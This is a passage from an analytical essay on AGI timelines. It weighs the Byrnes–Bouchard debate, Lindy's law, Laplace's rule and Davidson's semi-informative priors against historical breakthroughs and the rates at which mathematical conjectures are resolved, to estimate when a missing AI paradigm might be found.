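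Byrnes expects the algorithms that lead to superintelligence to be obscure until very shortly before it arrives. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, he compares their obscurity to that of probabilistic programming, which beats a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses and some keen supporters, while "mostly nobody cares". If he is right, neglected ideas are still candidates, although he gives no way to tell which of them will succeed.

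### Seven years from an obscure paper to an industry

In comments from October 2025, Byrnes challenged Bouchard's claim that a new paradigm is extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI within seven years. He asked Bouchard to imagine being told in 2018 that an approach described in "an arxiv paper or two" would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years. Over the same period, the best AI systems would go from failing a school science test for 13-year-olds to passing doctoral exams in every field and solving new olympiad problems. Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called this extremely unlikely, yet language models did it.

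Byrnes's argument is a good one against relying on a feeling that seven years is too short. People had that feeling in 2018 and were wrong. It also shows that at least one approach can grow from a niche to a vast industry in that time. But Byrnes picked the approach that grew fastest, and its starting date is debatable. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had built a neural language model by 2003, which would make the lag 22 years. The industry had also not produced AGI by 2025, and Byrnes himself thinks language models never will.

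Bouchard argued that if language models are the path to AGI, the lag from first demonstration to AGI would be 9 to 14 years, because seven years had already passed and people who expect AGI soon usually think it needs another two to seven. If language models are not the path, Bouchard saw no reason to use their growth to predict how long the right approach will take.

The reply correctly distinguishes commercial success from AGI. None of the eight ideas in the first table has produced AGI, so their lags end at an earlier, easier point than the development lag does. They can serve as estimates of the whole development lag only if the next paradigm's first success at scale is AGI itself. Byrnes expects something like that, but most other forecasters do not.

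The figure of 9 to 14 years is weaker evidence. It assumes that language models will lead to AGI and that they will do so soon, and Bouchard rejects both assumptions. Even if both are true, the figure shows only that one paradigm took longer than seven years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases, gives the next case a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. After one failure, the next paradigm has a 33% chance of taking seven years or less. The chance falls below 10% only after nine failures, and below 0.1% only after almost a thousand.

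Byrnes suggested starting at about 50–50, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more. This matches the first table, where four of the eight lags are seven years or less. If the dates are interpreted to give longer lags, only two are. So roughly 25% to 50% of these successful ideas reached scale within seven years. The chance of reaching AGI in that time should be lower, but we cannot tell from these cases how much lower.

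When Byrnes pressed for a reason, Bouchard said the claim rested on intuition from watching progress in AI, and offered some longer comparisons. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between backpropagation and AlexNet, and 73 between the first theory of artificial neurons in 1943 and AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Bouchard also cited a 2024 interview in which LeCun said his own research plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI, which means at least 12 years from the plan's publication in 2022. Sutton, whose plan also dates from 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, but Bouchard was unsure whether Sutton meant building AGI or only knowing how to build it.

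LeCun's estimate is the more useful of the two, because he has good reason to be optimistic about his own plan. As Byrnes pointed out, Sutton's weakens Bouchard's case, because a 25% chance within eight years is far from extremely unlikely. Bouchard had already argued that both men were describing goals more than forecasts, and that AI researchers have often been too optimistic. That is true, but correcting for optimism might reduce 25% to 10% or 5%. Getting close to 0.1% would take a much larger correction.

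Bouchard also made one causal argument, that investors and universities rarely fund basic AI research outside the mainstream, so whoever writes the crucial paper may be unable to continue the work. This argument seems weaker now than it would have in 2025, because investors have since put more than $2 billion into AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, both of which reject the mainstream approach. But both companies have famous founders, and Bouchard was worried about people who aren't famous.

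Late in the exchange, the two realized they were partly measuring different periods. Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its *first* obscure paper to superintelligence. He argued only that it need not take that long from the *last* obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He added that the right paradigm might already be ten years old.

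The history of deep learning fits both claims. Backpropagation spent decades out of favour, and then deep learning rose quickly. LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning in 2013, and within a few years it was one of the three most influential in machine learning, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*. But an idea stops being obscure because it has begun to succeed, so the time from its last obscure paper to scale will nearly always look short. That paper is a poor starting point for a forecast because nobody can identify it until later. For an idea that works on a small scale in 2026, the wait also includes the years it will remain obscure.

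A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected to Byrnes's belief that a simple idea will need little development. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, even though they took many years of research to reach their present level. Byrnes expects existing data centres and expertise to speed up the next paradigm, but titotal, another participant in the exchange, doubted how much would carry over to a different approach.

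The exchange did not change Bouchard's forecast. Byrnes objected only to the extreme confidence, and wrote that he would not have objected to a chance of less than 20%. Bouchard replied that the 0.1% was the overall chance of AGI by 2032, and that the chance of a seven-year lag was a separate question, for which Bouchard had given no number.

If there was a 10% chance that someone had already found the right idea by late 2025, the chance of developing it within seven years would have to be below 1% to match the overall forecast of less than 0.1% for AGI by 2032. With Byrnes's figure of 50%, this route alone would give AGI by 2032 a 5% chance. Bouchard could resolve the conflict with the forecast by putting the chance that the idea already existed far below 10%, but called that chance "basically unknowable".

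## What does the time since the last paradigm say about the next one?

The transformer, the last breakthrough of its size, came out nine years ago. If we know nothing else about such breakthroughs, Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of another by 2029, a 50% chance by 2035 and a 25% chance of none before 2053. In May 2026 Scott Alexander used the early end of that forecast to argue against people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. He gives no figure for the late end, which follows from the same rule.

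### A family tree of AI methods

Alexander arranges AI methods in a family tree on Astral Codex Ten. It branches at neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with layers between its inputs and outputs) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The earlier AGI's branch splits from the one that led to today's chatbots, the bigger the breakthrough still needed and the longer the wait under Lindy's law.

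Alexander doubts that the branches split any earlier than deep learning. He argues that the human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to copy the brain's learning on a computer. Several commenters at Astral Codex Ten replied that brains do not use backpropagation and keep learning as they work, so the two kinds of network differ greatly despite the shared name. Alexander compared this to the difference between coal and nuclear plants, which are both power plants. The example of the brain supports the claim that some neural network can be generally intelligent, but it doesn't show that deep learning is close enough to the right kind. If the branches split at the multi-layer perceptron, the last advance of that size came 59 years ago, and the same rule moves the median date from 2042 to 2085.

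### Deriving the odds

Let *a* be the number of years since the last breakthrough of the relevant size. The version of Lindy's law that Alexander uses is:

P(wait longer than *t* years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula equals one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median wait is *a*. For a 25% chance of a breakthrough, the formula must equal 75%, so *a* + *t* is four-thirds of *a* and *t* = *a*/3. For a 75% chance, it must equal 25%, which gives *t* = 3*a*.

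| Chance that the breakthrough has come | Wait | Transformer size (*a* = 9) | Deep learning size (*a* = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | *a*/3 | 3 years (2029) | 5 years (2031) |
| 50% | *a* | 9 years (2035) | 16 years (2042) |
| 75% | 3*a* | 27 years (2053) | 48 years (2074) |
| 90% | 9*a* | 81 years (2107) | 144 years (2170) |

Alexander says the wait in the top row is about as long as the forecasts of people who expect language models to reach AGI. But those forecasts are central estimates, while the top row gives a date with only a one-in-four chance. His median wait is 9 or 16 years, compared with their 3 to 5, and his figures cover only the discovery of a new paradigm.

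His argument still works against people who dismiss AGI because it needs a new paradigm. They have to believe that the paradigm is almost certainly far away, and the elapsed time doesn't support that. The formula gives a 40% chance of an advance the size of the transformer by the end of 2032, and a 27% chance of one the size of deep learning.

However, the formula does not support a forecast of AGI around 2030. It gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years, but also a 25% chance of a wait longer than 27 years. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly for the average to converge. Counting every wait over 100 years as exactly 100 gives an average of 22 years for a transformer-sized advance, and raising the cap to 1,000 years gives 42, so the average depends mostly on the cap. Alexander calls the law a "useful upper bound" because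 he expects growing research effort to speed up progress, but it can at most be an upper bound on the median wait.

### Why the elapsed time should matter at all

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the same formula to the Berlin Wall. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, recounts that Gott visited the Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and predicted that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years. These bounds are *a*/3 and 3*a*, the 25% and 75% points in the table above. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

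Gott assumed that he had visited the Berlin Wall at a random moment in its life, so the fraction *f* of that life already over was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The Wall, then *a* years old, would stand for more than *t* further years only if *f* was below *a*/(*a* + *t*), and the chance of that is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

He later tested the method on 44 Broadway plays, using a 95% interval for each play's remaining run that goes from 1/39 of its current age to 39 times it. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within their intervals. Of 313 world leaders, 94% left power within theirs. These results are good, but the intervals are very wide. For the transformer, the same method predicts a successor between 12 weeks and 351 years from now, which is little help in judging whether nine years is a good median.

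A second derivation of the formula fits breakthroughs better because it doesn't rely on the false assumption that we are observing AI research at a random moment. It assumes that a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving every year, but that nobody knows what that chance is. Ord shows that if every rate up to some maximum is equally likely at the start, the forecast approaches Lindy's law as time passes, because a long wait is evidence of a low rate. If the yearly chance were either 30% or 5%, with even odds between them at first, nine years without a breakthrough would leave a 94% probability that it was 5%. The forecaster would then expect a longer wait because ideas of this size are probably rare, even if the field had not become any worse at finding them.

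Alexander's version of Lindy's law has a median of *a*, but other versions have different medians. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law, said that the *average* remaining life equals the age. That version has a shorter tail and puts the median for a transformer-sized advance at under 4 years. Nassim Taleb has proposed a mechanism in which a thing's robustness drifts randomly until the thing fails, which gives a median of three times the age, or 27 years. Gott's reasoning and the unknown-rate argument both support Alexander's version, but a forecaster who says only "Lindy's law" could mean any of these.

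Ord also points out that a calibrated forecast can be inaccurate. If you guessed at every birthday that a person would live as long again, half your guesses would be too low and half too high. But you would give a five-year-old five more years and an 80-year-old another 80. A life table is much more accurate. Gott's derivation depends on "knowing exactly nothing", so any information about how long similar things last should change the forecast.

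Alexander accepts this limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published earlier the same month, he recommended the law only "in conditions of true ignorance". He gave the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, and very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago. He also used the law to estimate a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), that AI's rapid improvement, which he dated from seven years earlier, in 2019, would end within two years.

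### How the rule would have done in the past

Commenters at Astral Codex Ten tried the law on earlier dates. In 2007 it would have put the next big advance after the multi-layer perceptron 40 years away, but deep learning came three years later. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have predicted an equal advance in one more year, but eight years later there still isn't an agreed one. The law gave a 7% chance of an advance that soon after 2007 and an 11% chance of a wait that long after 2018. These are poor results, but the commenters picked years just before or just after a breakthrough, when the law always does worst. Someone who had applied it every year from 1967 to 2010 would have guessed too early until mid-1988 and too late from then on. The early and late errors would have balanced exactly, but very few of the forecasts would have been useful.

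Another commenter pointed out that the law's forecasts contradict each other as time passes. Suppose the next paradigm does arrive in 2035, today's median date. Someone applying the law in 2034 would expect to wait another 17 years. The median date moves two years later for every year without a breakthrough, so a forecaster who follows the law looks much like one whose predictions keep slipping.

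Byrnes's date is also moving later, but half as fast. In the same comments he gave 5 to 25 years "from now", about a year after he first published that range, and added that it might be more or less. Repeating the range moves both ends a year later, which is the right update only if a year without a breakthrough is no evidence about how often breakthroughs come.

### Counting the gaps

Forecasters have some evidence of how long such waits last, because Alexander's list includes earlier ones. Starting from 1967, the gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. One commenter took their mean, about 14 years, and pointed out that the last advance was only two years old. Starting from 2010 instead removes the longest gap and cuts the mean to under 5 years. The mean depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of advances between them, so adding a forgotten advance between those dates lowers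 it.

A plain mean ignores the current wait, just as Lindy's law ignores the earlier ones. The unknown-rate argument can use both. If *L* is the time since the first advance on a list and *n* is the number of completed gaps, the formula becomes:

P(wait longer than *t* years) = (*L* / (*L* + *t*))^(*n* + 1)

With no completed gaps, this is Lindy's law again. With at least one, the average wait is finite.

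| Advances counted | Gaps in years | Mean gap | Median wait from 2026 | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2010 | 7, 5, 2 | 4.7 | 3 years | 1–7 years |
| All since 1967 | 43, 7, 5, 2 | 14 | 9 years | 3–19 years |
| Transformer size or larger, since 1967 | 43, 7 | 25 | 15 years | 6–35 years |
| Deep learning size, since 1967 | 43 | 43 | 24 years | 9–59 years |

The medians range from 3 to 24 years, even though the dates all come from one list. The top two rows are forecasts for the next advance of any size that would belong on the list, including one as small as step-by-step reasoning, so the lower two are more relevant to someone who thinks AGI needs a bigger change. The lower two give longer waits than Alexander's 9 and 16 years because they include the 43 years for which his list has no advances.

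Several commenters said he should have included backpropagation (1986). If that was an advance the size of deep learning, the medians in the lower two rows fall to 11 and 15 years, close to Alexander's figures, and its omission accounts for most of the difference.

Alexander replied that he would give recent gaps more weight, since the conditions behind them may have changed. Counting only from 2010 leaves one completed gap for a transformer-sized advance, the seven years to 2017, and gives a median wait of about seven years. Starting in 2010 is reasonable if AI research sped up around then, but one gap is not enough evidence that it did.

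The number of years since the last paradigm may also be the wrong kind of evidence. Alexander suggests that new paradigms have let progress continue after an old one stopped improving with scale. He argues that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving, and that if scaling stalls they will spend a few months trying existing proposals. On that view, the date of the next paradigm depends on when language models stop improving and hardly at all on the age of the transformer. A critic in the comments asked why, in that case, the multi-layer perceptron had no successor for 43 years. Slow computers explain much of that delay, but a stalled field could still lack the right idea even with plenty of hardware.

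### Landmarks chosen in hindsight

The list of advances is a judgement made in 2026. One commenter called the transformer a clever improvement on earlier translation networks, and another traced its parts to work from 1997, 2014 and 2015. If the transformer is left off the list, the last large advance is deep learning, and the median wait rises from 9 years to 16. Other methods that dominated machine learning for years, such as support vector machines, don't appear on the tree. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same problem with the law in general, since anyone using it has to decide which thing's age to count. A commenter on Alexander's essay jokingly counted the 300,000 years that modern humans have lived without AGI, which puts its arrival around the year 302026.

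Recent advances are especially hard to judge. The entries for 2022 and 2024 are added components, and a list made in 2060 might omit both, just as Alexander's omits the LSTM of 1997. The gaps may therefore seem to shrink partly because people look more closely at the recent past. In May 2026, one commenter gave reasoning inside the network, without written-out steps, as an example of a next breakthrough and found it hard to imagine waiting more than ten years for it. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reportedly does this. If so, the commenter's example arrived within four months, as another added component.

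A list can also omit an advance because nobody has recognised it yet. Someone drawing up the tree in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, might well have left out the transformer. If there is a 10% chance that an equally big successor already exists in some neglected paper, the median wait for the discovery falls from nine years to about seven.

### If AGI needs more than one

Alexander's calculation gives the wait for the next paradigm, which may not be the last one AGI needs. A commenter observed that a sceptic can escape his conclusion by supposing that AGI is 20 to 100 paradigms away. If breakthroughs of a given size come at a steady but unknown rate, Lindy's law extends to several of them:

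P(at least *m* breakthroughs within *t* years) = (*t* / (*a* + *t*))^*m*

If AGI requires two transformer-sized advances instead of one, the date by which it has a 25% chance of arriving moves from 3 years away to 9, and the median moves from 9 years to about 22. If it requires 20, the median is about 255 years. But Alexander counts five advances of any size since 1967, and the commenter gave no reason to expect 20.

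Two or three advances are more plausible, since Hassabis listed three unsolved problems and three of Marcus's four goals remain unmet. But each advance may be smaller than the transformer was. If AGI needs three more components, each the size of step-by-step reasoning, *a* is only 2 and the median wait for all three is about 8 years, slightly less than for a single advance the size of the transformer.

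## What do breakthroughs outside AI suggest about a missing ingredient?

Breakthroughs outside AI suggest a longer wait for a missing ingredient than AI's own recent history does. Famous mathematical conjectures typically stay open for about a century, and powered flight came 104 years after the first modern design for an aeroplane. The most thorough attempt to forecast AGI from such cases gave it about an 8% chance by 2036. But that forecast is for AGI itself, and a single missing ingredient should be easier to find.

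The 8% comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. He deliberately leaves out how AI works and how good it has become, which forecasters are supposed to consider afterwards.

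### Laplace's rule and its flaw

Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* straight failures is 1/(*n* + 2), which is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

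If each year of AI research is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

The trouble is that in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The result also depends on the length of a trial. With one-month trials, the chance within ten years rises to 99%, and with two-year trials it falls to 83%.

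### How Davidson corrects it

Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/*N*, which expresses how hard the project looked before anyone started. After *n* failures, his formula is:

P(success in the next trial) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number *v* is the count of imaginary successes, which he calls virtual successes, and it controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and 50 years then pass without success. With *v* = 1, the estimate falls to 1 in 150. With *v* = 0.1 it drops to 1 in 600, which Davidson finds too large a reaction to 50 unsurprising failures, and with *v* = 10 it barely moves. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *v* = 1, the yearly chances combine into:

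P(no success in the next *t* years) = (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *t* − 1)

Setting *N* = 2 gives Laplace's rule, and *N* = 1 gives Lindy's law. Davidson warns that both underestimate how long something will last if we had reason from the start to expect it to last a long time.

To choose *N*, he looks at four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year probability | How informative he finds it |
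|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, he lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-year probability of 1 in 76. But the list contains only successes, so his cautious figure is 1 in 300, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success within a century. The second class gives an upper limit. If fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and the expected number to arrive within a decade is below 0.5, no single project can have a very high yearly chance of success. The third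 class also gives an upper limit, which assumes that only two technological developments in history have had a comparable effect.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. His central figure is 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the years since 1956 will count as 70 failures. The chance of another ten years without AGI is then (300 + 70 − 1) / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 369/379, or 97.4%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 2.6%. The median wait from the end of 2026 is 369 years.

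| First-year probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

His overall estimate is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. This is higher than the 4.2% in the table mainly because it also counts trials by researchers' work and by computing power, both of which have grown quickly. The estimate includes a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible. If no AGI arrives by the end of 2025, it falls to 4.6%.

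The table also shows that 70 years of failure alone cannot justify a very low forecast. Calculated from the end of 2026, Bouchard's estimate of less than 0.1% by the end of 2032 would need a first-year probability of about 1 in 6,000 or lower, which is like expecting in 1956 that AGI would take six thousand years. Bouchard argues instead from the faults of current systems, which Davidson's method ignores. Davidson accepts that ignoring them makes his near-term figures too high, since the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. In 2026, the method also leaves out evidence for a higher figure, because his isolated forecaster would not know that AI systems now write software and prove theorems.

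A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that giving one a probability makes no sense. Davidson can partly avoid this objection because he chooses the first-trial probability to give a plausible chance of success over 50 or 100 years, so the result is almost the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But someone still has to judge what chance is plausible over a century, and that judgement determines most of the answer.

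### From AGI to one missing ingredient

Davidson's forecast is for AGI itself, so it includes the years of development after the last key idea. The probability of discovering that idea by any given date should therefore be higher than the forecast's probability of AGI by then.

An appendix to his report makes it possible to estimate how much higher. Davidson supposes that AGI needs several independent ingredients and keeps the chance of finding all of them within a century at 25%. The more ingredients AGI needs, the easier each one must be. With five ingredients, for example, each has a first-year probability of about 1 in 30. Applying his formula to an ingredient still missing at the end of 2026 gives these chances:

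| Ingredients needed in total | First-year probability of each | Last ingredient found by 2036 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 2.6% | 6% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 5.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 1/60 | 7.2% | 16% |
| 5 | 1/30 | 9.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 1/17 | 10% | 22% |

Forecasting the discovery of AGI's last missing ingredient, instead of AGI itself, can make the probability up to four times as high. The discovery is still more likely to come after 2050 than before, because researchers have already spent 70 years failing to find the ingredient.

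That estimate assumes researchers have been looking for the missing ingredient since 1956. If they could only start looking once deep learning worked, the count should start around 2012. With a first-year probability of 1 in 30, the chance of finding it by 2036 then doubles to 19%, and the median wait falls from 99 years to 43. A forecaster therefore needs to say what is missing. People have wanted machines that learn like a child since the field began, but keeping a large language model from forgetting old skills is a much newer goal.

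The result also depends on there being only one ingredient left. In another of Davidson's calculations, three remain, and Laplace's rule sets generous odds of finding each. As of 2020, the chance of finding all three is 0.8% by 2036 and 22% by 2120. These chances would be the same if AGI needed 1,000 ingredients and researchers had already found 997, because the model treats the difficulty of each as unrelated to the rest. That assumption is too pessimistic for a field in which one discovery often makes the next easier.

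### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are a purer case of a missing idea than technologies are, because proving one doesn't require building anything. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) uses a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, updated in 2020. The analysis includes unsolved conjectures by treating each one's current age as the minimum time needed to resolve it. The results closely fit a curve on which half of the remaining conjectures are resolved every 117 years.

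With a half-life of 117 years, an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, a 6% chance in a decade and a 14% chance in 25 years. The Riemann hypothesis is ordinary among these conjectures, since on this curve 37% would stay open for at least 167 years, as it has.

On such a curve, an old conjecture is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. In Davidson's model, by contrast, each year of failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so the yearly chance of success should decline. This decline may be missing from the list because conjectures proved within a few months seldom become famous, so many of the easy ones were probably left out. AI Impacts warns that biases of this sort probably distort the data.

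The rate may also be out of date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, working with varying degrees of autonomy, solved more than half of the research-level problems in a test called First Proof. According to Scientific American, a language model has at least twice solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with little human input. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, says GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on. If this continues, conjectures will be resolved much faster than one in 170 a year. It is less clear whether a missing learning algorithm would also be found faster, because a computer can check a proof, but a promising algorithm may look useless until someone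 uses it to train a model of the right size.

### Sudden jumps in technology

The group behind the conjecture data also published a 2020 study of 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It looked for single events that moved a trend forward by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate, and found ten clear cases. The group chose some of the trends by asking people for likely examples of such jumps, so they are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

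These results measure how far performance jumps when something new arrives, not how long people waited for it, so they bear less on discovery time than they may seem to. Several of the ten cases did not need a missing idea. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge were far bigger than their predecessors mainly because someone decided to pay for them. Only nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors of 1987 clearly followed from a recent scientific discovery. The study is more relevant to Byrnes's claim that the next paradigm will go from unimpressive to superhuman within two years. In *Foom & Doom 1* he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely get a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier.

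### The cases in the debate

Byrnes says there are at least a few examples, including wheeled suitcases, the torpedo bat, the original Bitcoin and, "arguably", nuclear chain reactions. The table below adds his other two, the Riemann hypothesis and Pearl's work on causes. Powered flight and controlled fusion are useful comparisons because flight and fusion already occurred in nature, which showed that they were possible.

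| Case | Working example beforehand | Main obstacle | From early idea to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | None known | A discovery, then engineering | 9 years (1933–1942) |
| Causal inference | People's everyday reasoning | An idea | About 70 years (1921–1990s) |
| Controlled fusion | Stars | Engineering | 102 years (1920–2022) |
| Powered flight | Birds | Both | 104 years (1799–1903) |
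| Riemann hypothesis | None | An idea | 167 years, if the proof holds |
| Wheeled suitcase | Carts and trolleys | Demand | Few people were trying |
| Torpedo bat | None | Attention | Few people were trying |

The nuclear chain reaction is the best precedent for an early AGI date. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in September 1933, soon after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard did not know which element would work. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 without realising it, and nobody followed up the chemist Ida Noddack's suggestion that they might have. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence at the end of 1938, and Fermi had a reactor running four years later. Physicists had overlooked the missing ingredient in published results for over four years, but development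 was quick once they recognised it. Byrnes expects a similar pattern for AI.

Flight fits his account less well. In 1799 George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, which was most of the basic idea. Aviators still needed a light engine and a way to control the machine in the air. The Wright brothers worked out the control themselves and flew about four years after they began. Experts predicted the date badly. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that flight might take one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that it would take fifty years.

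Experts were too optimistic about fusion. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that it powers the stars, and by 1939 physicists understood the main reactions. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control it within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. Stars hold their fuel together by gravity, which no laboratory can copy, so they proved that fusion was possible but not that people could achieve it with the means they had.

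Mathematicians have been no better at judging which missing ideas are close. Around 1920, David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that the youngest people present might see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none of them would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proof about 2 to the power √2 came first, in 1930, and the proof of Fermat's last theorem followed in 1994.

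The small inventions are the weakest evidence. Bernard Sadow patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972, long after both wheels and suitcases were common, and shops at first doubted that anyone would want it. The torpedo bat, which is thickest closer to the batter's hands, became famous in 2025. Both show that people can overlook an easy improvement for decades. But hardly anyone was looking for either one, whereas thousands of researchers are trying to improve learning algorithms. Byrnes also needs an example that unlocked a "massive new" capability, and the bat did not. Pearl's framework is a better parallel, since many capable statisticians had long worked on cause and effect, though Sewall Wright's causal diagrams had anticipated part of it in 1921.

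### The brain as a working example

Byrnes considers the human cortex the strongest evidence that a better algorithm exists. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is built from about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Humans invented farming, science and rockets using this one design, without modification. Byrnes also argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because its description has to fit into the genome.

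The genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but the limit is loose. Its three billion letters of DNA can hold about 750 megabytes, far more than the code needed to train a language model. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but a small fraction of it could still hold a complicated design.

Neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's learning algorithm for decades and have not found it. Byrnes agrees, writing that dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict one another and that the simulations based on them are toys. He takes this as a sign that an important discovery is still waiting, but it is equally a sign that the discovery is hard. If the search began in 1949, when Donald Hebb proposed how connections between neurons might change during learning, it will have failed for 77 years by the end of 2026. Even Laplace's rule, which is too optimistic,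 then gives only an 11% chance of success in the next ten years.

The brain shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical system. Ruling out impossibility makes little difference in Davidson's model. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300, a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible lowers the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.2%. Birds likewise showed that flight was possible for all of human history before 1903. A working example can also supply hints, as soaring birds did when the Wrights were thinking about control, or mislead, as flapping wings did for many earlier inventors. AI researchers may not need the cortex's algorithm, just as the Wrights didn't need feathers. If so, neuroscience's failure to find that algorithm is weaker evidence about their chances.

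### One idea or any of several

Conjectures and long-sought technologies are the most relevant comparisons for a missing idea, because capable people wanted the answer and could not find it. The base rate of breakthroughs on these problems is far lower than the base rate from AI's own history.

| Basis | Target | Chance within ten years of the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's formula, 1 in 300 | AGI | 2.6% |
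| Conjectures | One particular problem | 6% |
| Davidson's formula, one ingredient of five, sought since 1956 | One particular ingredient | 9% |
| The same, sought since 2012 | One particular ingredient | 19% |
| Lindy's law from 2010 | Any advance the size of deep learning | 38% |
| Lindy's law from 2017 | Any advance the size of the transformer | 53% |

The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest, largely because the figures estimate the chances of different things. The conjecture rate is the chance of solving one problem named in advance, while Alexander's use of Lindy's law counts any advance that is big enough. If any one of ten ideas would supply what AI lacks, and each has the same 6% chance of being found within a decade as a conjecture has of being solved, the chance of finding at least one is 45%, assuming the ten searches succeed or fail independently. If they share an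 obstacle, the chance is lower.

Byrnes expects the missing ingredient to be one particular kind of algorithm, so the lower rates apply to his forecast. At the rate for conjectures, the algorithm would have a 14% chance of being found within 25 years, yet he says that superintelligence will "probably" arrive by then. He uses the Riemann hypothesis to help explain why nobody has found the algorithm yet, but the rate for conjectures implies a date well beyond the end of his range.

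## Do more researchers and more money bring a new paradigm sooner?

More researchers probably shorten the wait for a new paradigm, but how much depends mainly on whether work on language models counts as part of the search. If it does, and research effort grows by 20% a year, the median wait for an advance as big as the transformer falls from nine years to about three. If only work on alternatives counts, and that work has stayed flat, the median stays at nine years.

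### How fast the field is growing

Nobody has a complete count of AI researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures for people who have published AI research, filed patents or released models. These figures total about 523,000 people in 21 countries, including 220,520 in the United States. The data leave out China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country, so the world total must be much higher.

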